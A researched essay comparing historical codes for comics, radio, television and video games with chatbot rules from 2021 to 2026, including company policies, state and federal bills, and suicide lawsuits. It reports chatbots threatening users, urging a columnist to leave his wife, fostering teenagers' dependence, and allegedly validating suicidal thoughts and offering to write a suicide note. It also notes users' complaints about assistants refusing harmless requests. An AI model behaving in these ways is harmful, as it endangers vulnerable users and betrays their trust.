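Television spread faster than radio had. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Television and Juvenile Delinquency* (1956) reports that in 1946 the United States had seven stations and a few thousand sets. By May 1955 it had 418 commercial stations and some 33 million sets, and about 28 million households could watch at home. The audience included children too young to read or to go to the cinema alone. At one Connecticut junior high school, pupils with a set at home watched for an average of 27 hours a week, nearly as long as they spent in school. At a Maryland elementary school, parents chose the programmes in only 6.1% of cases.

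Radio and television programmes faced the same charge as comics, and the public blamed both about equally. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 70% of adults put at least some of the blame for teenage crime on mystery and crime programmes on television and radio, and 70% put at least some on comics. About a quarter blamed the programmes "a great deal". Older people were much more likely to blame either the programmes or comics.

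Campaigners also had figures on television violence. Researchers for the National Association of Educational Broadcasters watched a week of New York television in January 1953 and counted 3,421 acts and threats of violence, 15% more than in a similar week a year earlier. Part of the increase came from longer broadcasting hours, since the hourly rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.2. The rate was about twice as high during children's viewing hours as at other times. But a count like this treats a sheriff drawing a gun the same as a murder. The psychologist Eleanor Maccoby testified to the senators that it matters who does the killing, why, and what happens to the killer.

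The television industry had learned from radio and cinema. Its trade association, then called the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, put its Television Code into effect on 1 March 1952, three months before a House subcommittee opened hearings on immoral and violent programmes. Thad Brown, the association's director of television, told the subcommittee that the industry had moved so early because "the shadow of incipient censorship by Government regulation was evident." He pointed out that six states had set up film censorship boards before the film industry adopted a code in 1926, and that no state had done so since. The House hearings produced no recommendations to the FCC. The Senate's delinquency subcommittee then held television hearings in 1954 and 1955.

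Much of the television code resembled the rules for comics. Broadcasters had to make criminals unsympathetic, treat the police with respect and avoid teaching viewers how to commit crimes, and they could not use "horror for its own sake". But the section on children opens with a statement that crime, violence and sex are part of the world, and that some proper presentation of them helps a child understand it. Broadcasters were also expected to take special care when children were likely to be watching. This left room for different programmes late at night, while the Comics Code made no similar allowance for comics.

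The code was enforced lightly. A board of five unpaid members met at least four times a year to consider complaints, and could ask the association's directors to withdraw a station's right to show the code's seal. Losing the seal didn't affect a station's licence or its membership of the association. By October 1954 the board had brought no cases. The association's president said this was because stations had always responded at once to its suggestions. But the senators concluded that the networks' and stations' internal checks were "either bypassed or are ineffective in many instances". One FCC commissioner, Frieda Hennock, wanted the commission to announce that it would stop renewing the licences of stations that kept showing children so much violence. Her colleague Rosel Hyde opposed giving any government agency the powers of a censor, and that position prevailed.

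The idea of protecting certain hours returned in the 1970s. In 1974 congressional committees told the FCC to report on what it would do about violence and sex on television, and its chairman, Richard Wiley, held talks with the heads of the networks. In 1975 the broadcasters' association added the Family Viewing Hour to its code. Stations were not to show entertainment unsuitable for a general family audience in the first hour of the networks' evening schedule or the hour before it (7 to 9 p.m. on the east coast). Writers and producers sued, and a federal judge ruled against the arrangement in 1976. The association abandoned the whole Television Code in 1983, after the Justice Department challenged its advertising limits as a breach of competition law.

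The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required manufacturers to put a V-chip in new television sets with screens of 13 inches or more, so that parents could block programmes by rating. The law gave the industry a year to devise ratings before the FCC could have an advisory committee recommend some. Broadcasters introduced age ratings in January 1997, from TV-Y for all children to TV-MA for mature audiences. Parents' groups complained that these gave little information about a programme's content, and later that year most networks added letters for violence, sex and coarse language. Broadcasters still use this system and rate most of their own programmes.

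### Video games

Children played video games in arcades in the 1970s and at home in large numbers in the 1980s. Burton's *Playing a Dangerous Game* (2025) traces alarm about particular games from *Death Race*, a 1976 arcade game in which players drove over small figures called gremlins, to the Columbine school shooting in 1999. Burton argues that games alarmed people partly because they were becoming more realistic.

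The realism of video games was an issue in 1993. *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game, used digitised images of real actors, and a winning player could tear out an opponent's heart. Its publisher brought it to home consoles that September, after a year in arcades. *Night Trap* used filmed scenes of young women under attack in a house. Critics accused it of encouraging violence against women, although the player's task was to save the women.

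Of the two big console makers, Nintendo allowed only a bloodless version of *Mortal Kombat*, while Sega let players unlock the blood with a code and put its own age rating on the box. In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings at which the two companies attacked each other's policies. Lieberman then introduced a bill that would have created a federal commission to oversee ratings if the industry didn't set up an acceptable system.

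The industry chose ratings, and its new trade association set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in September 1994 with five categories: Early Childhood, Kids to Adults (now Everyone), Teen, Mature and Adults Only. Short descriptions on the box list content such as blood or strong language. Publishers show the board the most extreme material in a game, and its raters assign a category. The raters don't consider whether good triumphs over evil, and a publisher may put almost anything in a game if it accepts the resulting rating.

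No federal law requires games to be rated, but console makers won't allow an unrated game on their machines and most large shops won't stock one. Most also refuse games rated Adults Only. That rating therefore works much like a ban for publishers who want to reach a large market, and they often cut material to avoid it.

Alarm about violent games returned in April 1999, when two students at Columbine High School in Colorado killed twelve fellow students and a teacher. Both had played *Doom*, a shooting game, and one had designed his own levels for it. Congress held further hearings, and campaigners shifted their focus from labeling games to restricting their sale. Several states and cities passed laws against selling or renting violent games to minors. Under California's 2005 law, shops could be fined up to $1,000 for each violation. Courts blocked these laws, so the ESRB's ratings, now more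 than thirty years old, remain the main restriction on games in the United States.

### What recurred and what did not

| | Comics | Radio | Television | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Young audience** | Already very large by 1948 | Grew with radio ownership in the 1930s | Grew from almost nothing after 1946 | In arcades from the 1970s, at home in the 1980s |
| **Main charge** | Delinquency | Frightened, overexcited children; indecency | Delinquency; later, violence and sex in general | Violence, especially in realistic games |
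| **Who pressed** | Prosecutors, Wertham, a Senate subcommittee | Parents' groups, the FCC | Parents' groups, Congress, the FCC | Senators; states and cities after Columbine |
| **Main rules** | One standard for all comics | Limits on children's programmes; decency for all | One code with extra care at certain hours; age ratings from 1997 | Age ratings |
| **Who enforced them** | A reviewer, backed by distributors | Networks and stations, under threat from the FCC | A weak industry board; later, parents with a V-chip | The ESRB, console makers and shops |
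| **How long** | 1954–2011 | Network rules from 1935; industry code from 1939 to the early 1980s | Code 1952–1983; ratings since 1997 | Since 1994 |

Concern for children was the main reason for restrictions in all four cases, even where the rules also applied to adults. The Mae West affair comes closest to an exception, though much of the outrage was about families listening together.

Industries also wrote codes to avoid harsher restrictions. CBS acted within weeks of Prall's warning, the comics publishers within months of the hearings, and television broadcasters before their hearings had begun. The television ratings of 1997 were different because Congress had already passed a law that left the industry only the choice of designing the ratings itself. Hearings were usual but not essential. In 1935 the networks rewrote their rules for children's programmes without a hearing, after a warning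 from a regulator who controlled their licences.

The rules also tended to come before the research. The broadcasters admitted this in 1939, and the senators who investigated comics wrote that much of the subject still needed careful scientific study. This fits Orben's account that evidence about a technology comes too late to guide policy. The rules weren't necessarily wrong, since people sometimes have to act before they have the evidence.

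The restrictions differed most in how they affected adults. The comics industry cleaned up its product for everyone, whereas the games industry let publishers keep violent content and rated games by age. Changing attitudes to censorship probably explain some of this, as does the way people bought each medium. A child could buy a comic for ten cents, without a parent, from a newsdealer who had never opened it, so an age label would have stopped very few sales. A console game cost fifty dollars or more, and a parent often paid for it. Television fell in between, because the industry could separate audiences only by time of broadcast until the V-chip let parents block programmes at home.

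The rules also made fewer moral demands. The codes of the 1930s and 1950s required respect for parents, police and marriage, while the ESRB only describes a game's content and says what age it suits.

### Did a wider audience set off the restrictions?

Television in 1952 is the best case for the idea. Westerns and crime dramas were already familiar from radio and the cinema, but the television audience was new, growing fast and included very young children. But broadcasters drew up their code as worry about delinquency was rising, and it is hard to say how much the new audience and this worry each contributed. Early radio is also a mixed case, because radio ownership and thriller serials spread in the same years.

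In other cases, the restrictions came well after mass adoption. Comics had tens of millions of readers by 1948, but the harshest restrictions came six years later, after a surge in horror titles and during a scare about youth crime. NBC already had its radio audience when Mae West offended listeners. Nearly every American home had a television long before the Family Viewing Hour and the V-chip. Children had been playing video games for well over a decade when *Mortal Kombat* introduced a new kind of content, and the wave of state laws on game sales came only in response to a massacre.

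A large young audience therefore looks more like a precondition than a trigger. Without it, few people would have cared what was in a comic or a game, but it could exist for years before anyone imposed serious restrictions. When they came usually depended on new content, a frightening crime or a politician who took up the cause. These few cases all ended in restrictions, so they can't show how often a medium gains a mass audience and nobody minds. The Dutch adults who stayed calm about ChatGPT in 2023, as it was becoming a household name, suggest this does happen.

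If AI follows this record, rule changes should cluster around deaths that people blame on a chatbot, or around new features such as erotic role-play, even when the number of young users has barely changed. The number of users will therefore be a poor guide to when the rules change.

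## The written rules of AI assistants, 2021 to 2026

Companies restricted what chatbots could say well before chatbots had a mass audience. As with the older media, new kinds of content prompted these early rules more than the number of users did.

### Three early restrictions

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the Utah startup Latitude, was one of the first popular products built on a language model. Players typed what their character did, and the model wrote what happened next. The game attracted 100,000 players in its first month, December 2019, and by spring 2021 more than 20,000 people were playing each day, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Many players liked to write sexual stories. One player, who had discovered a security flaw, analysed 188,000 adventures and found sexually explicit words in 31% of them.

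In April 2021 OpenAI told Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon, that some players were using OpenAI's model to generate sexual stories about children. Latitude could adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence, or quickly build its own. Latitude explains in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that "the risk of getting shut down was real." On 26 April it began testing its own filter without telling players, according to Utah Business's *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. The filter was crude, and players complained that a phrase such as "8-year-old laptop" could set it off. Latitude's staff also read private stories to check them. The model sometimes wrote prohibited content unprompted, because its training data contained similar material, and Latitude banned some players for that text.

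Players protested, and in August 2021 Latitude stopped reading their stories. It also agreed on a looser system with OpenAI. When a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would continue the story with its own, slower models instead of blocking it, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. Sexual content about children remained forbidden. Because Latitude had no other supplier, OpenAI had much the same power over it as distributors once had over comics publishers.

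In February 2023 Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers, from a waiting list of more than a million people. In long conversations it sometimes threatened users, and it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, explaining that long conversations confused the model. Users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft raised the limits within days, then several more times.

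The same month, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, an AI companion app with about two million users, to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that the app had no real age check and could expose children to unsuitable replies. Replika's maker removed erotic role-play for users everywhere around the same time. Some customers who had come to think of their chatbot as a partner were distraught. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February.

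All three companies loosened their rules within about four months, after complaints from users. Comics publishers took 17 years to make the first big revision to their code. A software company can reverse a rule overnight, and it hears from its customers directly. AI Dungeon's problem was that children appeared as characters in its stories, and Replika's was partly that children used it. The complaints about Bing had little to do with children.

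### Meta and Character.AI

By 2025 the main worry was teenagers who talked to chatbots as friends or romantic partners. That August, Reuters reported on leaked guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and had been removed, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). Meta later announced controls that would let parents block their children's chats with AI characters and see summaries of the topics discussed.

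Meta had announced in May that its assistant had a billion monthly users. Many of them were on apps popular with teenagers. This audience had evidently not been enough to make the company write strict rules, and it changed its existing rules after the leak.

Character.AI, whose users chat with characters that other users have created, went much further. On 29 October 2025, when it had about 20 million monthly users, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce that limit week by week. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. Nolan reported that the company cited questions from regulators. It also faced several lawsuits, at least one connected to a teenager's suicide. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was questioning it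 and six other companies about chatbots and children.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the change a "good first step". But she said the company hadn't explained how it would check ages, and hadn't dealt with how suddenly losing a chatbot might affect teenagers who depended on it. The distress of Replika's users two years earlier suggests that her worry about sudden loss was reasonable. Jain also argued that the features that make users dependent were still there and affect adults too.

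### OpenAI's separate rules for adults and teenagers

OpenAI loosened its rules in early 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the revised document held that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" so long as the model does no significant harm. The model should still refuse to give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but it should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and without an agenda. Most of the document consists of defaults that users, or businesses building on the model, can change, but a smaller set of OpenAI's rules overrides their requests.

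The document also names three goals, including maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate", a business phrase for being tolerated by governments and the public. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that these are the company's goals and aren't meant as direct instructions to the model. Television executives had a similar goal in 1952, when they adopted a code to preempt government censorship.

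On 16 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced separate rules for adults and teenagers. Three weeks earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had sued the company, and on the day of the announcement bereaved parents testified to a Senate subcommittee about chatbots. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI internally described its policy as "Treat our adult users like adults". ChatGPT would not flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asked. It should not give instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts one.

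For teenagers, ChatGPT would do neither. If a teenager was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and if it couldn't reach them in an emergency, it would contact the authorities. When the company was unsure of a user's age, it would apply the rules for minors. Adults might have to show identification in some cases or countries, which Altman called a privacy compromise worth making.

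OpenAI's plan to set stricter rules for teenagers and looser ones for adults depended on telling the two groups apart. In mid-October, Altman announced that verified adults could have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. OpenAI postponed this "adult mode" to early 2026 and shelved it in March.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons for the decision, drawing on Financial Times reporting. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When trained on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Some employees couldn't see what the project had to do with the company's mission. OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed it, The Decoder reported, and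 one feared that the company would create a "sexy suicide coach". The age-prediction system still mistook too many minors for adults.

The Next Web suggests that OpenAI may have put adult mode on hold mainly because some investors saw "relatively small upside" in return for the risk to its reputation. That same week, OpenAI had listed lawsuits over users' deaths among the top risks to its business. But it had also just closed Sora, its video generator, and investors wanted it to concentrate on products for work, so ordinary cost-cutting may also have been part of the reason. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to go ahead. Earlier industries seldom promised to do such research before a launch, though OpenAI did so only after two delays and considerable opposition.

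The rules for teenagers went ahead. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its model specification, as it explained in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). They commit it to four things:

- putting teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals
- encouraging offline relationships and sources of help
- treating teenagers neither as small children nor as adults
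- being open about what they can expect

The model has to take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and sexual role-play, and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, wanted adults to supervise young people's use of AI thoroughly and talk to them about it, which a model specification can't ensure.

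Age prediction, introduced the following month, determines who gets these protections. It considers how old the account is, when its owner is usually active, how use changes over time and what age the person has given. For anyone it takes to be a minor, OpenAI restricts violence and role-play, and also depictions of self-harm and content that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards.

OpenAI doesn't want to follow Character.AI in keeping teenagers out. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares that to making an earlier generation wait until 18 to use the internet. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. This supports the case for access, but it doesn't show that other uses are rare, because a teenager who asks for help with algebra and confides in the chatbot in the same week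 would also be counted.

ChatGPT for Teens followed in August. It steers students who seem to be taking a shortcut on an assignment towards Study Mode, which guides them through the work with questions. It also reminds users to take breaks and can alert a parent to signs of an eating disorder. According to OpenAI, the chatbot should not use romantic language, foster emotional dependence, or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. The company's earlier rules had covered flirting and romantic role-play, so in less than a year it had widened the restriction to romantic language in general.

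### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic, by contrast, admits only adults to its consumer version of Claude. In December 2025 it said it looked for users who said they were minors and closed their accounts, and that it was developing ways to detect less obvious signs of age. Other businesses could offer minors products built on Claude if they added safeguards. Anthropic also prohibited sexually explicit content for adults, so its rules were stricter for both adults and minors than those OpenAI had planned. An adults-only rule is simple, but it denies teenagers the help with learning that OpenAI emphasises, and teenagers who get past it use a product designed for adults.

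Elon Musk's company xAI was more permissive. In July 2025 it gave its assistant, Grok, a flirtatious animated companion called Ani, and it soon added a "spicy" setting for generated images and video. Around the new year, users prompted Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in several places opened investigations. In January 2026 xAI stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, but it kept the companion characters.

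### Laws on chatbots

California's governor signed SB 243, one of the first American laws on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. The law's text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines them as chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. A general assistant that remembers its users could well fall under this definition.

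If users might reasonably think they are talking to a person, the company must tell them they aren't. It must also have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis line. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

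The law restricts written content less than OpenAI's own rules for teenagers do, since it does not expressly forbid a romantic or erotic text conversation with a minor. Its duties towards minors also apply only when the company "knows" the user's age. This gives a company a reason not to find out, although one that already predicts ages would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

Other states soon followed. In August 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covered 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By November it covered nearly 126 in 37 states. Most bills never become law, so these totals are a better measure of legislators' interest than of actual restrictions. The August version listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states, including a few from 2025. Both Republicans and Democrats had sponsored these laws.

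The newer laws go beyond SB 243. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), early laws mainly required companies to disclose that a chatbot was AI and to have basic safety procedures, while the 2026 bills often also aimed to prevent designs meant to keep users talking. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that most of the new laws required companies to take reasonable measures to prevent romantic interaction with minors, emotional manipulation, and claims to be human or sentient. OpenAI announced similar rules in August, after several states had passed their laws. It may therefore have designed parts of ChatGPT for Teens to comply with those laws, although it had restricted romantic role-play before most of them existed.

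California passed more restrictions in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Congress was considering stricter measures. The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in April, would make children under 13 use a family account that a parent controls. Teenagers would need a parent's consent, and companies would have to close the accounts of teenagers who lacked it. Parents with a family account could set time limits and read every conversation. The bill would not require companies to verify anyone's age, but it would hold them responsible for what a reasonable company would have known.

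A Senate committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act that summer, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The House had already passed its own package of online safety bills, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Another Senate bill, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026).

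Some critics think Congress is overreaching. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the CHATBOT Act as a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers use AI (Mullin (2026), *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). The bill gives parents some choice of settings, but a teenager whose parents refuse consent could not lawfully keep an account, even for schoolwork. Parents' access to conversations could also discourage some teenagers from asking for help, since McBain, Cantor and colleagues found that most young people who turn to a chatbot when upset tell nobody.

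The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, warns against a moral panic. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that every new technology sets off a "legislative reflex" to protect children, and that legislators are now copying age checks and bans from social media. Ambrose mostly objects to the choice of remedy, however, and thinks that recent suicides and shootings show a clear need for regulation. The paper supports parental controls, better handling of conversations about suicide, and a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's.

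School authorities have imposed some of the broadest restrictions. In September 2026 New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported. Being designed for learning does not exempt an assistant from these rules. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens as a study aid a month earlier.

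### How the new rules compare with the old codes

Concern for minors was again the main reason for restrictions, though those on Bing were the clearest exception. Companies also wrote many of their rules while legislators or regulators were threatening to act. Character.AI said so, and OpenAI's timing suggests the same, although OpenAI had probably been working on separate rules for teenagers before the Senate hearing.

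The threat of legislation was more credible for chatbot companies than it had been for the comics and video game industries. Congress held hearings on comics in 1954 and on video games in 1993, and each industry avoided federal legislation by regulating itself. Chatbot companies have also published their own rules, but states have passed laws anyway. Unlike comics publishers, the companies have not agreed on a common code, so one may bar minors from its assistant while another allows them to use its assistant with restrictions.

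The old codes mostly governed what a story could show, such as a vampire or a sympathetic criminal, but many of the new rules govern how a chatbot may treat the person it is talking to. It must not flirt with a teenager, pretend to have feelings or encourage dependence, and it may have to suggest a break. The closest older example is the 1939 radio rule that stopped actors from urging children, in character, to buy the sponsor's product. Otherwise the new rules look more like the standards for teachers or counsellors.

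This weakens the analogy with comics. Most people would let a 15-year-old read a love story but would object if an adult stranger wrote the same 15-year-old love letters, and their objection doesn't depend on a theory about the effects of romantic fiction. Evidence that comics or games did little harm therefore tells us fairly little about whether a chatbot should flirt with a child. That evidence is more relevant to a ban on violent or frightening stories, which resembles the old codes quite closely. A chatbot isn't an adult stranger either, and research is needed to find out whether talking to a chatbot affects teenagers in a similar way.

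Companies can also now sort users by their predicted age. Game ratings rely on shops or parents to enforce them, but an AI company restricts each account itself, and may do so even if the user never gave an age. This avoids holding adults to one standard for all ages, as the Comics Code did, but the company has to monitor how everyone uses the product, including adults the restrictions aren't meant for.

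Rules for adults have loosened while those for minors have tightened, and game ratings had a similar effect. OpenAI widened what its models could discuss in February 2025 and promised adults more freedom that September. But the loosening has been uneven, because OpenAI gave up its most ambitious plan and some states require companies to remind adults as well as minors that they are talking to AI.

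### Audience growth or outside pressure?

ChatGPT's audience rose throughout this period, but OpenAI's rules did not move steadily in one direction.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT | What OpenAI did | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Under 500 million | Widened the range of permitted topics | Looser |
| September 2025 | 700–800 million | Announced separate rules by age | Stricter for minors, looser for adults |
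| October 2025 | 800 million | Announced adult mode | Looser for adults, if launched |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | 800–900 million | Added under-18 principles and age prediction | Stricter for minors |
| March 2026 | About 900 million | Shelved adult mode | Planned loosening cancelled |
| August 2026 | About 1 billion | Launched ChatGPT for Teens | Stricter for minors |

Growth alone can't explain why the company announced adult mode at 800 million users and dropped it at 900 million. Audience size also doesn't predict which companies have strict rules. AI Dungeon had to install a filter when it had about 20,000 players a day, while Meta had permissive guidelines for an assistant with a billion monthly users.

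Outside pressure matches the timing much better. OpenAI announced its rules for teenagers shortly after the Raine lawsuit, Character.AI acted while regulators were questioning it, and Meta changed its guidelines after a leak. Investors seem to have mattered most for adult mode, where OpenAI could compare a modest new source of income with the cost of further scandal. Scrutiny of social media may also have encouraged AI companies to add safeguards sooner, as ABC News suggests. Meta's $18 billion settlement with American states over the safety of its platforms, agreed in the summer of 2026, came too late to explain the rules of 2025, but it showed other companies how expensive delay could be.

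Audience growth still matters because it helps produce the pressure. With a hundred million minors using ChatGPT each week, some will come to harm in any year, whether or not the chatbot contributes, and some of their families will sue. A product with a few thousand users might never have such a case. Growth also makes each case more newsworthy because more families use the product.

A large audience also creates pressure to loosen the rules. Most of ChatGPT's users are adults, and many of them dislike an assistant that refuses harmless requests or talks to them like teenagers. OpenAI is trying to satisfy both these users and parents, whereas comics publishers could satisfy only one group at a time and chose parents.

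## Case reports: from Wertham's patients to chatbot deaths

Case reports made public the deaths that pushed AI companies and legislators to act. Earlier case reports contributed to the alarms about comics and radio. Researchers have since checked two famous sets of those earlier reports and found a different fault in each.

### Wertham's files

In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham used clinical cases to argue that crime comics corrupted children. The book helped bring about the Comics Code, but it had no citations or bibliography, and almost no researchers could see Wertham's papers until 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, then compared the book with the clinic notes behind it. In *Seducing the Innocent* (2012), Tilley concluded that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence" (quoted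 in SF Encyclopedia, *Wertham, Fredric*).

The first three of the table's five examples come from the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, and the other two come from Tilley's lecture *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham's lies* (2019).

| Child | In Wertham's book | In the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Boy, 13, on probation | A devotee of *Batman*, who compared Batman and Robin to his own abuse of another boy | He preferred *Superman*, *Crime Does Not Pay* and war comics, and the other boy had earlier assaulted him |
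| Carlisle, 15 | Five different boys, aged 13 to 15 | One boy, who also said he had learned about robbery from films |
| Dorothy, 13 | A truant because she admired a comic-book heroine | Also a runaway and gang member with a reading disability; Wertham never met her |
| Ralph | Aged 11; he attacked a smaller boy, as characters in comics do | Aged 13, with a heart condition; nobody at the clinic had met him |
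| Vivian | Aged 12; she retold a theft from a love comic | Aged 13; the story came from a crime comic, and her stepmother wanted to put her in an institution |

A sixth case shows how much these changes could matter. Wertham described an 11-year-old, "Gerald", who stole from shops with a gang of older boys. One night two policemen followed them, and Gerald turned and shot at one with a BB gun. Wertham claimed the boy had learned his contempt for the law from comics.

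According to the notes, the boy was Richard, aged 12. He was out that night with seven other boys, one of whom, Paul, fired the gun. Richard didn't own a gun, though he said he would like to. Wertham's colleague Hilde Mosse had treated him, and her notes record that older boys had abused him when he was eight. His favourite comics were about Captain Marvel, whom he liked for fighting criminals. Because Richard didn't fire the gun, the shooting, the most alarming part of the story, is not evidence of how comics affected him. Tilley believes that comics gave him hope, but that is also a guess.

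Some of Wertham's evidence was genuine. Carlisle did say that one comic was instructive about burglary, and Tilley wrote on Boing Boing that she found unaltered material as well as altered. But Wertham's argument would have failed even if all his notes had been accurate. His patients were children whom schools, courts and the police had picked out because they were in trouble. More than 90% of American children read comics at the time, according to the market surveys Tilley cites, so about nine in ten young delinquents would have been comics readers even if comics had no effect. Wertham needed to know whether delinquents read more crime comics than similar children who stayed out of trouble, and he couldn't learn that from his files.

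### The night the Martians landed

On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, much of it in the form of news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The next day's *New York Times* had the headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact", and newspapers across the country described people fleeing their homes or needing treatment for shock.

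Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton, gave these stories scientific backing in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). His team interviewed 135 people, more than 100 of whom it chose because the broadcast had upset them. Such interviews can help explain why some listeners were frightened, but they can't show how many were. For that, Cantril relied heavily on a national poll taken about six weeks after the broadcast. He estimated that 6 million people heard the play, 1.7 million took it for news and 1.2 million were frightened or disturbed.

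Ratings from that night suggest a smaller audience. The C. E. Hooper company telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and only 2% reported listening to Welles, according to *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013). Many more people had tuned in to NBC's rival variety show. Pooley and Socolow suspect that weeks of sensational coverage influenced what people later told pollsters. They also think newspapers were glad to make radio look irresponsible because radio had been taking their advertising. When researchers asked six New York hospitals, none had a record of treating anyone because of the broadcast.

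Some people were frightened. For *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), the historian A. Brad Schwartz read nearly 2,000 letters that listeners sent to Welles and the FCC, and about a quarter came from people who had been scared or had seen others panic. Unlike many of Wertham's cases, some of these stories may well be true. The mistake was to treat them as typical of the country. Even Cantril's estimate of 1.2 million disturbed listeners was less than 1% of Americans, and being disturbed by a radio play is much milder than running into the street.

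### Two lawsuits over deaths

Most of the public evidence about deaths linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits. The two most influential are *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and he had become romantically attached to it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. She alleged that they had knowingly offered children a dangerous product that drew her son into a sexualised relationship and made him dependent on it.

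*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chatbot discussed suicide with him extensively without urging him to talk to his family or a professional. The published extracts are more mixed than that summary. At one point the chatbot told him not to talk about hurting himself. In their last exchange, he wrote about coming "home" to it, and it encouraged him to. Someone who saw only that message could have missed what he meant, but the chatbot had earlier messages in which he had been explicit.

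Character.AI argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument that early in the case and let most of the claims proceed. The two sides then reached a mediated settlement (also mentioned in KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million*, 2026), so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to the death. The company went bankrupt in October 2026. It was facing several suits over the deaths of minors, but it also had serious revenue problems, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

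Adam Raine, who was 16, died on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege, in a complaint summarised by their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Zuromski and colleagues report that it also offered to write a suicide note for him. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents say OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

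On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. In its formal answer that November, it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use and bypassed its safeguards.

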